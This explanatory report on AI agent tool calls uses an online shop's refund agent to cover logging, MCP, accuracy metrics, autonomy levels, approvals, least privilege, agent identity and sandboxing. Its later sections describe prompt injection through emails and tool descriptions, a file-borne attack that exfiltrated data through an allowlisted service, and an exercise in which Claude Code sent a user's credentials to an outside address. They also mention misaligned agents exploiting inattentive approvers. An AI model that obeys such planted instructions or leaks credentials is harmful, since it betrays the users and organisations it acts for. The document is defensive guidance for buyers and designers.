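Finally, the harness writes a log entry. A useful entry contains the time, the call ID, the tool's name, the arguments, whether the permission check allowed the call, and the result. If the shop logged only the model's request, a blocked refund would look the same as one that went through. It also helps to log how the harness configured its request to the model. OpenAI lets developers force the model to call a particular function, and a forced call reflects the developer's choice of function rather than the model's.

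### What vendors call these things

OpenAI calls the practice "function calling" or "tool calling". Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls it "tool use". Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* divides tools into built-in tools, which Google manages, and custom tools, which developers define through function calling.

| Vendor | Name of the practice | Tools the customer's software runs | Tools the vendor runs |
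|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Function calling or tool calling | Function tools and custom tools | Built-in tools such as web search |
| Anthropic | Tool use | Client tools | Server tools |
| Google | Function calling, for developers' own tools | Custom tools | Built-in tools |

"Custom tool" is the easiest of these terms to misread because Google and OpenAI use it differently. Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* uses "custom tools" as another name for function calling, so `issue_refund` is a custom tool there. For OpenAI, a custom tool accepts free text, while a function tool accepts arguments that follow a schema. `issue_refund` has a schema, so OpenAI would class it as a function tool. If a contract requires the supplier to "list all custom tools", a supplier using OpenAI's definition could leave out `issue_refund`.

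The vendor that designs a tool may not be the one that runs it. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, but the customer's application runs those tools, with whatever access that application has. OpenAI lists a shell tool that can run in OpenAI's containers or on the customer's system. If a supplier says its agent uses "only the vendor's standard tools", the buyer needs to ask whose machine they run on.

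When the vendor runs a tool, the customer's harness also can't check each call before it runs. If a model requests a web search through one of Anthropic's server tools, for example, Anthropic's software normally runs the search and returns the output to the model before the customer's application receives anything. The customer can still decide whether to enable web search.

### The Model Context Protocol

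A tool may also come from another company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent. It works with the model, keeps the conversation and enforces security policies. The host creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, a program that offers tools or data.

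In the shop's case, the support application is the host, and its harness performs most of the host's functions. If the payment provider offers an MCP server, the host creates a client to connect to it. The server receives the refund request but not the whole conversation. The provider can therefore check that order 4471 cost $64, but it cannot judge whether the customer's email justified a refund.

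An MCP server can offer resources as well as tools. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous version of the standard, defines resources as context and data for the user or the model, and tools as functions for the model to execute. The shop could offer its returns policy as either a resource or a tool. If the application loads the policy as a resource at the start, the model doesn't need to request `check_policy`, and the kettle case takes three tool calls instead of four.

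"Server" and "client" mean different things in MCP than in Anthropic's terms for tools. An MCP server can be a small program on an employee's laptop, whereas Anthropic's server tools run on Anthropic's infrastructure. An MCP client is a connector, whereas a client tool is one that the customer's application runs.

MCP also has a message called `tools/call`, which the client sends to the server after the model makes its request. The model's requests and these messages don't always match one to one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that needs more information can reply that it requires input, and the client then sends a second `tools/call` with a new ID, so a log of MCP traffic contains two calls for one model request.

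The standard separates two kinds of failure. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error covers failures such as a value out of range or a breach of a business rule, and the client should pass it back to the model so that the model can correct the request and try again. A blocked $640 refund is a tool execution error. An incident report that adds up "failed tool calls" would count it alongside a crashed payment service, even though the blocked refund shows that a control worked.

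The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, so a product can comply with MCP without letting anyone stop a call that issues a refund.

### When one call does many things

Each call to `issue_refund` refunds one order, but the main argument of a tool that runs code is text that may contain any number of instructions. Checking the schema is nearly useless here, since a command that lists files and a command that deletes them are both valid text. Some tools also accept several commands at once. For example, LangChain notes that OpenAI's shell tool can execute multiple commands concurrently.

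Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty, and the shop's staff ask an agent with a code tool to refund all 20 buyers. The model writes a short script with a loop, the harness runs it, and the script sends 20 instructions to the payment provider. The model made only one tool call, so the harness had only one opportunity to stop it.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a safer arrangement. The model still writes a program, but OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment with no direct network access. The program can reach other systems only through the tools the developer has enabled. When it gets to `issue_refund`, it pauses and the shop's application receives an ordinary function call. Each of the 20 calls has its own ID and the ID of the program that made it. The shop can check each call separately, as OpenAI tells developers to do. OpenAI still recommends direct calls by default for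 writes and for anything that needs approval.

Even this arrangement fits the definition of a tool call only loosely, because the model requested one program and a loop in that program produced 20 requests. If the list of buyers had contained 2,000 names, the same code would have produced 2,000 requests without the model evaluating any of them separately.

Agents that operate a computer screen can also need many tool calls to produce one effect. To make a refund on the payment provider's website, an agent might open the page, click on the order, type "64" and click a button to confirm. That could take a dozen tool calls, of which only the last moves money, and the request for that call specifies only a click at a certain place on the screen. If several orders are ticked and the button refunds all of them, that one click makes several refunds. An investigator would need a screenshot or the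 provider's own records to know what the click did.

### Four ways to count one run

Much of the confusion in logs and contracts comes from treating tool calls, API calls, actions and side effects as the same unit. An API call is a message from one program to another through a defined interface. The harness makes one whenever it calls a model hosted elsewhere, and usually at least one more when it runs a tool. An action has no fixed technical boundary, and people use the word for a tool call, a step that matters to the business or a whole task.

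The table gives counts for two of the shop's runs. In the kettle case, each tool sends one API call, except that the harness sends the refund instruction twice because the payment provider's first reply never arrives. In the recall, the staff supply the order numbers, the model writes the script described above, and the harness runs it on the shop's own computer. The script sends one instruction per refund and no emails.

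| Unit | Kettle case | Recall of 20 kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 1 |
| API calls, including those to the model | 10 | 22 |
| Actions | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 or 20 |
| Side effects | 2 | 20 |

The kettle case had four times as many tool calls as the recall, but the recall had ten times the side effects. The ratio of model calls to tool calls can also change, because a model may request several tools in one output. If the model had requested the order and the policy together, the kettle case would have taken four model calls instead of five.

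If the provider had processed the first refund instruction and only its reply was lost, the second instruction could pay the customer again, for a total of $128. The model's request would still be correct and there would still be four tool calls, but there would now be three side effects. The usual protection, which OpenAI recommends wherever possible, is to make the operation idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. The provider can do this by recognising the second instruction as a copy of the first.

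MCP lets servers label their tools, and in principle the shop could use the labels to count writes separately from reads. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four such labels, called hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it deals with outside entities. An application should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside entities. Many servers don't label their tools, and a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the standard requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The labels also describe the tool rather than the individual call, so a shell tool has the same label whether the command lists a folder or deletes it.

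The choice of unit affects what people pay. Anthropic charges for input and output tokens, and may add a charge for server tools, such as a fee for each web search. The recall could therefore cost the shop less in model fees than the single kettle, since it took two model calls instead of five. If the contract doesn't define "action", a supplier that sells an agent at 50 cents per action could bill $0.50, $1 or $2 for the kettle case, and $0.50 or $10 for the recall.

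Incident counts vary just as much. Suppose the script contains a mistake and refunds every buyer twice the price. The shop can report one faulty tool call or 20 wrong payments. If its policy requires escalation after ten "erroneous actions", the mistake is escalated only if each payment counts as an action. Side effects are the best unit for measuring harm, tool calls for studying how the model behaves, and API calls for estimating load. An error rate such as "one in a thousand" means little unless the reader knows which unit is in the denominator.

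### What a standard log records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic record, the span, describes one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the model call its own span and uses a separate operation, `execute_tool`, for running a tool. A harness that follows the conventions throughout would record five model calls and four tool executions for the kettle case.

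Much of what an investigator would want is optional, though. A span for a model call must include the type of operation and the provider, and the conventions recommend including token counts, the reason the model stopped and other details. The messages to and from the model, which contain the arguments and results of tool calls, are opt-in because they are likely to include personal data. The tool definitions, which can be very long, are also opt-in. With only the default fields, the shop's log could show that `issue_refund` ran after the third model call without showing the $64, the customer's email or the description the model received.

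Turning everything on would copy customers' emails into the logging system, which creates a privacy problem. The conventions allow software to filter or shorten the messages. For the refund tool, the shop's own code could log the order number, the amount and the provider's refund ID, but not the emails.

A tool's span also may not show what happened inside the tool. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, explains that developers can follow what happens inside a tool call if the tool accepts the conversation's ID and sends its own spans. The recall script does neither, so its 20 payments would appear as one execution of a code tool.

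The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development and had made no official release from there by 21 August. According to a version history by Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the provider field, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span's name. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but produce logs with different fields. A contract that requires "OpenTelemetry logging" should name the version and list the optional fields that the supplier must switch on.

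### Measuring whether the calls were right

Suppliers often advertise a figure for tool-call accuracy, but one run can produce very different figures depending on the measure. Most of the measures that Lassiter and Bent set out for MultiCAT-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, are versions of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the needed calls that the agent got right, and precision is the share of the calls it made that were right. MultiCAT-Bench calculates both for the tool's name alone and for the full call, with all its arguments.

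Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, `check_stock`, which a refund doesn't require. The kettle case needs four calls, and the agent makes five. It looks up the order, checks the policy and sends the email correctly, but it requests a refund of $640 instead of $64 and also checks the stock.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-name recall | 4 correct names ÷ 4 needed calls | 100% |
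| Tool-name precision | 4 correct names ÷ 5 calls made | 80% |
| Full recall | 3 fully correct calls ÷ 4 needed calls | 75% |
| Full precision | 3 fully correct calls ÷ 5 calls made | 60% |
| Accuracy | Fully correct tasks ÷ all tasks | 0 of 1 |

The benchmark also combines recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For full calls this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%. Another measure covers only the arguments of correctly named tools. One of the refund request's two arguments was correct, as were all the arguments in the other three needed calls, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 4, or 87.5%. Depending on the measure, a supplier could truthfully report this run as 100%, 87.5%, 60% or a complete failure.

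Benchmarks also differ in what they count as correct. MultiCAT-Bench requires all the selected tools and arguments to match the expected answer, so the agent would fail the task for the needless stock check even if the refund had been right. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which tests models on 309 entries from a benchmark called BFCL v4, counts an entry as correct when every required call is present with the right arguments. Read literally, that rule ignores extra calls, so an agent that refunded $64 and also checked the stock would pass.

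The averaging method can also change recall. MultiCAT-Bench calculates recall for each task and then takes the average, while *M^3-Bench* (2025) adds up the calls from all the tasks before dividing. Suppose a second task needs one call and the agent gets it right. Full recall is then (75% + 100%) ÷ 2, or 87.5%, if averaged by task, but four correct calls out of five, or 80%, if pooled. Pooling gives more weight to long tasks, where agents often go wrong.

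None of these formulas measures how much harm a mistake does. Precision would still be 60% if the unnecessary stock check were instead an unnecessary email to the wrong customer. A buyer should ask for separate results for tools that have side effects, and for the number of unnecessary calls to them.

The scores also measure what the model requested, before the harness acts on it. If the shop's code enforces the $100 limit, it blocks the $640 refund, but the run gets the same score as one in which the shop paid the refund.

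## How to state what an agent may do

A contract or policy for the online shop's support agent should state separately what the agent can reach, what the shop has allowed it to do, when a person decides and in whose name the agent pays, because the shop can change any one of these without changing the others. If a supplier described the agent only as "authorised to issue refunds autonomously", a buyer would still have to guess all four.

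### Action space, authority, autonomy and identity

Reid and colleagues define an agent's action space as what it can reach through its tools, permissions and the systems it can connect to. Authority is what the responsible person or organisation has allowed it to do, which is often less. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a human deciding or approving each step. Identity is the account and credentials by which other systems recognise the agent, and its link to the principal on whose authority it acts.

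If the shop has coded the $100 limit into the harness, the four might look like this:

| Property | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Action space | Can read any order and the returns policy, refund up to $100 per call on any order, and email any address |
| Authority | May read the orders of the customer who wrote, refund each order once if the returns policy allows it, up to $100, and email that customer |
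| Autonomy | Pays refunds of up to $100 without approval and passes larger ones to staff, who decide |
| Identity | Uses its own account, `support-agent`, and acts for the shop; the head of customer service answers for it |

A $90 refund on an order nobody complained about is inside this agent's action space but outside its authority. The harness would allow the refund and the payment provider would pay it. If someone labels this "unauthorised access" in the incident report, investigators will look for an intruder, when the fault is that no code checks which orders the agent may refund. The shop can add that check. But it can't define all of the agent's authority in code, because someone or something still has to judge whether an email describes damaged goods.

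"Authorised" can mean that an access system approved a request, as it does in software, or that somebody entitled to allow the action did so, as it does in an organisation. The $90 refund could accurately be logged as "authorised" in the software sense. Reid and colleagues' definition of authorisation is closer to the organisational sense, since it requires that a principal has sanctioned the agent and that the agent's permissions have the right scope throughout its life. In a contract it is safer to write "the system permits" or "the shop allows", whichever is true.

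An agent's action space can also grow while the agent is running. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor because an agent may gain tools or channels that nobody considered when designing its controls. If the payment provider adds a tool for changing bank details to its MCP server, and the harness accepts new tools automatically, the support agent can change those details even though the shop never discussed it. The agent's authority has not changed, but a list of its tools from the day of purchase is now incomplete.

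*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency, meaning its capacity to act on its intentions, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Its example is an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision, which has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that regularly asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An organisation worried about an agent can therefore remove tools, add approvals or do both.

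### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and decides | Approves anything the agent suggests before it acts |
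| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs sign-off | Supplies missing credentials and approves or rejects actions |
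| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. To choose a format, a level 3 agent might ask the user what matters most to them. A level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it, and a level 5 agent writes the report without asking. OpenAI's Operator is at level 2 in this scheme, although "operator" is the user's role at level 1.

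The support agent seems to belong at level 4 if its users are the staff, who decide on refunds above $100. But the paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the kettle case is the customer, and she can hardly approve her own refund. The user can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent may get all its approvals from software. Anyone who uses the scale in a contract should replace "user" with a job title.

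The paper proposes that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on test tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they let people approve or reject its proposals, then let it consult them, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 90%, and the support agent handles 82% of cases correctly alone and 93% when staff can reject its proposals, it would be at level 4.

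This test measures how much help an agent needs, while the paper's definition concerns how much human involvement the agent's design allows for. An agent built to run without approvals could be rated level 4 because it passed only with the evaluators' help, and then act alone once the shop switched it on. A buyer should ask whether a quoted level describes the help the agent needed in testing or the involvement its design allows for.

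Bent's autonomy grades, which run from threshold through intermediate to advanced, mostly measure skill. A very capable agent that must ask before every step could be advanced on Bent's scale and at level 1 on the other scale, and "intermediate" does not correspond to level 3. A contract that specifies "medium autonomy" or "level 3" without naming the scale leaves it largely unclear what the agent may do.

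### In the loop, on the loop and approval

In the usual strict sense, a human is in the loop if the agent has to wait for a person at some point before it can continue. A human is on the loop if the agent continues by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Approval is narrower than either because it is a decision, made in advance, about one proposed action or a defined group of actions.

Not everyone keeps to these meanings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discuss supervision, approval and review together under the heading "human in the loop". Elsewhere they distinguish between monitoring and interrupting the agent while it works, requiring approval for decisions, and auditing and reversing actions afterwards. Under the broad usage, a supplier that offers only a monthly review of the logs could arguably claim a human in the loop, even though nobody could have stopped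 a refund before it was issued.

On-the-loop supervision requires someone watching, enough time to react, and a working stop control. The kettle refund might take a few seconds, so a supervisor is unlikely to prevent it but could prevent the next fifty like it. If the agent makes 300 refunds an hour and checking one takes a minute, a single supervisor can check 60 and the other 240 go through unchecked. For payments that are hard to recover, the shop needs to require approval first or delay the payment.

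Approvals fail in a different way, because an agent that asks too often trains its users to click "allow". In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn of this consent fatigue. They compare it to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login notifications that the person eventually approves one just to stop them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to gain approval for risky actions.

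An approval step is only nominal if the reviewer cannot make a real decision. The reviewer might see "Approve refund?" without the order, the amount or the customer's email, or have three seconds for each request. The harness might send the payment even if the reviewer refuses, or let the model change the amount after approval. The agent might also decide when to ask for approval. The six agencies say system designers or operators should decide this, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.

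A record of 500 approvals and no refusals could mean that staff approve requests without checking them, or that the agent made 500 good proposals. The shop can find out by disabling payment on a few test requests that staff ought to reject, such as a refund to a customer who never placed an order, and mixing them in with the real ones. If staff approve those too, the approval step isn't stopping bad requests.

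Asking for approval less often helps, provided the agent still asks about the right actions. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. An action logged as "approved" may therefore have been approved only by other agents. Fisher and Galluzzo also mention "flight plans", where the user approves a plan in advance. This reduces the number of questions, but a vague plan does little to limit what the agent may do. For example, a plan to "resolve today's complaints" would leave the support agent free to refund nearly anyone.

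Asking a person for information is different from asking for approval. MCP has a feature called elicitation for requesting more input from a person during a task. Asking which of two orders the customer meant is harmless, but asking for a password could let the agent impersonate the person who answers. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that MCP warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

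### The procurement agent with too much access

In security, a privilege is a right to read, change or run something. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights it needs for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply this to which resources an agent can use, which operations it can perform and how long its access lasts. For the support agent, this might mean a payment credential that can issue refunds but cannot change bank details, covers only this shop's orders and expires after an hour.

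The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that did the opposite. It deployed an agent to manage procurement approvals and deal with vendors, and to save trouble it gave the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluated these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromised a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gained all the agent's privileges, so the attacker could modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs looked legitimate because every action appeared under the trusted agent's identity.

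The agencies define one such failure, "privilege compromise", as an agent gaining more access rights than its function requires. The term sounds like an attack, but a misconfiguration can also cause it. By that definition, the procurement agent's privileges were compromised from its first day, before any attack. A contract that requires a supplier to report every "privilege compromise" within 24 hours would therefore cover a wrongly ticked box on a settings page, which the parties may not want.

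The agencies' examples of "scope creep" are permissions that were too broad from the start: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The term normally suggests gradual growth, but in the procurement case the other agents' trust grew while the permissions stayed the same. Anyone writing a policy against scope creep should specify whether it covers excessive permissions at launch, later additions or both, because a review of permission changes alone would have found nothing wrong with the procurement agent.

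A confused deputy is a program that uses its privilege for someone who lacks it. In the procurement case, the attacker sent carefully worded requests, and the agent did things that an ordinary user could not have done. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The remedy is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's. Before the support agent refunds order 4471, the shop's code should check that the person who wrote the email placed that order.

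Reid and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for an agent that persuades another agent to act for it, while in the six agencies' examples a human makes the request. An incident database using Reid and colleagues' definition would leave out the case of the insider and the firewall logs. Neither definition covers impersonation, in which an attacker steals the agent's credentials and uses them directly. Checking which requests the agent accepted will not reveal impersonation, because the agent was not involved.

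Delegation means passing some of one's authority to someone else. The shop delegates refunds to the support agent, which might delegate the payment to a separate refund agent. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to treat requests from other agents as already approved. The authority should therefore get narrower at each step. If the support agent may refund up to $100 on any qualifying order, the refund agent needs permission only to pay $64 on order 4471 within the next few minutes. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that any delegation they make without approval at least have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

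### Checking once or at every call

A system can check at start-up whether an agent may issue refunds and store the result, or it can check at every call. The two approaches behave the same until the agent's permission changes, after which the first still relies on the stored result.

Suppose a support agent starts at 9:00 with permission to issue refunds. At 11:00 the shop discovers a fraud and withdraws the permission. At 11:05 the model requests another refund. A system that checks permission only when the agent starts will pay it, because it still uses the result from 9:00, while a system that checks before each tool call will refuse. Engineers call the saved result a cached or stale authorisation. Restarting the agent would clear it, but somebody would have to know to do that.

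A check at every call can also consider the details of the request. At 9:00, before a customer has asked for a $64 refund on order 4471, the system can only decide whether the agent may issue refunds in general. When the agent makes the call, the system can compare the amount, the order and the requester with the shop's rules. The agencies recommend sending each request to a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether a particular action is allowed.

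A supplier can say its service "checks every call" even if it checks very little about each one. If the service checks only whether `support-agent` may use `issue_refund`, it will catch the withdrawn permission at 11:05 but still allow another customer's refund. It will also miss a harmful series of calls if each is acceptable alone. The shop must decide what happens when the service is down. Refusing every refund would annoy customers, but allowing every refund would remove the control when an attacker might have caused the failure. The agencies' general advice for uncertain situations is to stop and escalate to a person.

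Short-lived credentials are a compromise between the two. If the agent's credential expires every five minutes and the shop withdraws the permission, the agent loses access within five minutes even if nobody checks individual calls. That may be enough for a $64 refund, but not for a tool that can empty the shop's account.

### NIST's work on agent identity

All these checks depend on knowing which agent is making the request. Many agents log in as a person. If an employee called Alice gives an agent her password, the log records that Alice made the refund, and nobody can later show whether she or the agent did. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. A log could then record that `support-agent` acted for Alice.

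NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It distinguishes identification (establishing which agent this is), authentication (proving it) and authorization (determining what the agent may access). The project covers agents inside organisations that can control them and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would therefore cover the shop's support agent, but not a customer's personal shopping agent that writes to the shop.

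The paper names six standards or groups of standards. The shop could use them as follows:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data, relying on OAuth and OpenID Connect for access | Connects the agent to the payment provider |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens, digital passes that state what their holder may access | Gives the agent a pass for refunds only |
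| OpenID Connect (OIDC) | Confirms who has logged in, using identity tokens | Shows which employee approved a large refund |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running programs | Prove that a request came from the support agent's software |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes the agent's accounts everywhere when the shop retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Decides access from the attributes of users, objects and policies | Allows a refund only if the order belongs to the customer who wrote |

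These standards do different jobs, so a vendor that says "we use OAuth" has answered only part of a buyer's question. OAuth can carry a narrow permission or a very broad one. SPIFFE can prove that the support agent asked for a refund, but not that the shop wanted it to.

Another weakness of an ordinary token is that anyone who holds it can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, and they mention Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a standard that can make many stolen tokens useless by tying each one to its proper sender. They also describe Rich Authorization Requests, which allow permissions as specific as one refund on one order, and Transaction Tokens, which aim to carry a permission's limits along a chain of agents so that the authority shrinks as they delegate it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access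 tokens.

The concept paper mostly raises questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. This is a real difficulty, since an organization that could list every step in advance would have little reason to use an agent instead of a workflow. Another is what to do when an agent combines several pieces of data. An employee might be entitled to see each piece but not the combined answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper edited by South (2025), had already listed delegated authority among the complex long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

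No revised version of the concept paper has appeared. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis. The post *Back to the Future* drew on those comments, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The project is part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which produces voluntary guidelines. If a supplier claims to "comply with NIST's agent identity standard" and cites the concept paper, it is citing a list of questions and candidate standards.

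The project's vocabulary has also changed. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The definition of an agent is almost the same, so "SI agent" in a document based on that page does not necessarily mean a more powerful kind of system.

### Prompt injection and guardrails

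An agent with its own identity, narrow privileges and a check on every call can still receive hostile instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and gives it the instructions directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or a document. The attacker needs no password in either case, because the agent acts with its own valid credentials.

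The distinction is less clear for the support agent. A fraudster's email is direct injection if customers are the agent's users, but indirect if the staff are its users and emails are just material to process. A supplier that promises protection against "indirect prompt injection" could therefore argue that the promise doesn't cover hostile emails from customers. A contract is safer if it covers instructions from any source that has no authority to give them.

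Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem overlap, but prompt injection is a way of influencing a model, while the confused deputy problem is a misuse of privilege. An injection can make a chatbot without tools produce an embarrassing answer, but the chatbot has no privilege to misuse. The software-update agent became a confused deputy through an ordinary-looking request from an insider.

Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through its tools. A malicious tool description can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool, and the results a tool returns can also contain instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. They recommend plain, standardised descriptions and a list of approved tools and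 versions. The version matters because a supplier can change a description after the shop has reviewed it.

"Guardrail" is an especially vague term. The agencies use it for mechanisms such as rule-based filters, anomaly detection and machine learning systems that block prohibited behaviour, and they also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. Other writers include instructions to the model, so a supplier could call the shop's $100 limit a guardrail whether it is in the harness's code or only in the instructions. A buyer should ask what each guardrail runs on, when it runs, and whether it blocks an action or only discourages it.

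Filters that screen incoming emails are useful, but attackers can try again. If a filter stops 95% of hostile emails, a fraudster who sends 100 can expect about five to get through. If the agent can refund only the sender's own orders, once each and up to $100, those five emails can do only limited damage. If it has the procurement agent's privileges, one email is enough to do serious damage. Booth and colleagues ask separately which controls prevent injection and which limit its impact, and a supplier should be able to answer both questions.

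Some contracts instead require protection against "the OWASP Top 10". The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes several lists of major security risks. The six agencies refer to three: a general list from 2025, a list for LLM applications from 2025 and a list for agentic applications for 2026. The agencies caution that the LLM list focuses on weaknesses of language models and may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. The contract for the support agent should name the agentic list and its year.

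## How to check that an agent is sandboxed

A sandbox is an environment that enforces technical limits on what a program inside it can reach or change. If a supplier tells the shop that the support agent runs in a sandbox, the shop still needs to know which parts of the agent are inside and what the limits are. A sandboxed agent can still pay refunds to fraudsters, because the payment provider, which moves the money, is outside the sandbox.

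The *Sandbox* entry in NIST's security glossary collects definitions from older government publications. One, from 2000, describes a system that runs an untrusted application with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Another describes an environment that keeps potentially malicious software from "any system resources except those for which the software is authorized". A third, for machines that run several operating systems at once, covers isolating these systems so that they cannot interfere with each other, and restricting what each can use.

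The 2000 definition includes the word "usually", so a program with full internet access can still count as sandboxed. The definition based on authorised resources is only as strict as the list of those resources. If the shop authorises a program to use the whole customer database, the program can read every customer's address without leaving the sandbox. A contract that uses this definition should attach the list.

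The untrusted software in an agent is mostly code the model writes during the run, such as shell commands and scripts. The shop's developers wrote `issue_refund`, and it may well run somewhere else.

### Five kinds of limit

A sandbox can limit an agent's access to files, processes, network connections and credentials, and its use of computing time or money. Products often apply only some of these limits.

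File limits determine which folders a program can read, change or delete. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Reading and writing need to be checked separately. For example, the sandbox in Claude Code lets commands read files outside the workspace but write only inside it, so a supplier's claim that it "confines the agent to its workspace" would be true only of writing. The software that enforces file limits also has to check where a shortcut leads before allowing access, since a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

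A process is a running program. Process limits determine which programs the agent's code can start, which other processes it can see or stop, and whether it can gain administrator rights. If the shop's payroll software runs on the same server, the agent's scripts should not be able to detect it.

Network limits mainly control egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. They usually rely on an allowlist of permitted destinations, but a destination can offer functions that the person who approved it didn't consider. Cowork's allowlist includes Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", meaning taken out without permission.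 The company fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now recommends treating approval of a destination as permission for everything the agent can do there. For instance, if the shop's allowlist includes its mail provider, a script that can log in there may be able to email anyone. Indirect routes also matter, because a program with no internet connection may still be able to use an internal service that has one.

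Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. Keeping them outside the sandbox prevents the code inside from copying them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 attempts Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Filters that detect departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instructions came from the agent's legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have prevented the theft. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the sandbox a token with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

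This protects the payment credential from theft but not misuse, because the shop's harness will still use it for any refund request that passes its checks.

Computing limits stop a program that runs too long, uses too much memory or makes too many paid model calls. Without them, an agent can do damage just through the volume of its activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that sustained agent activity made one of the company's internal services unavailable. But these limits do little to control the agent's effect on the shop's bank account. The recall of 20 kettles needed only two model calls, so a cap of five model calls per task would have let all 20 refunds through.

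### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

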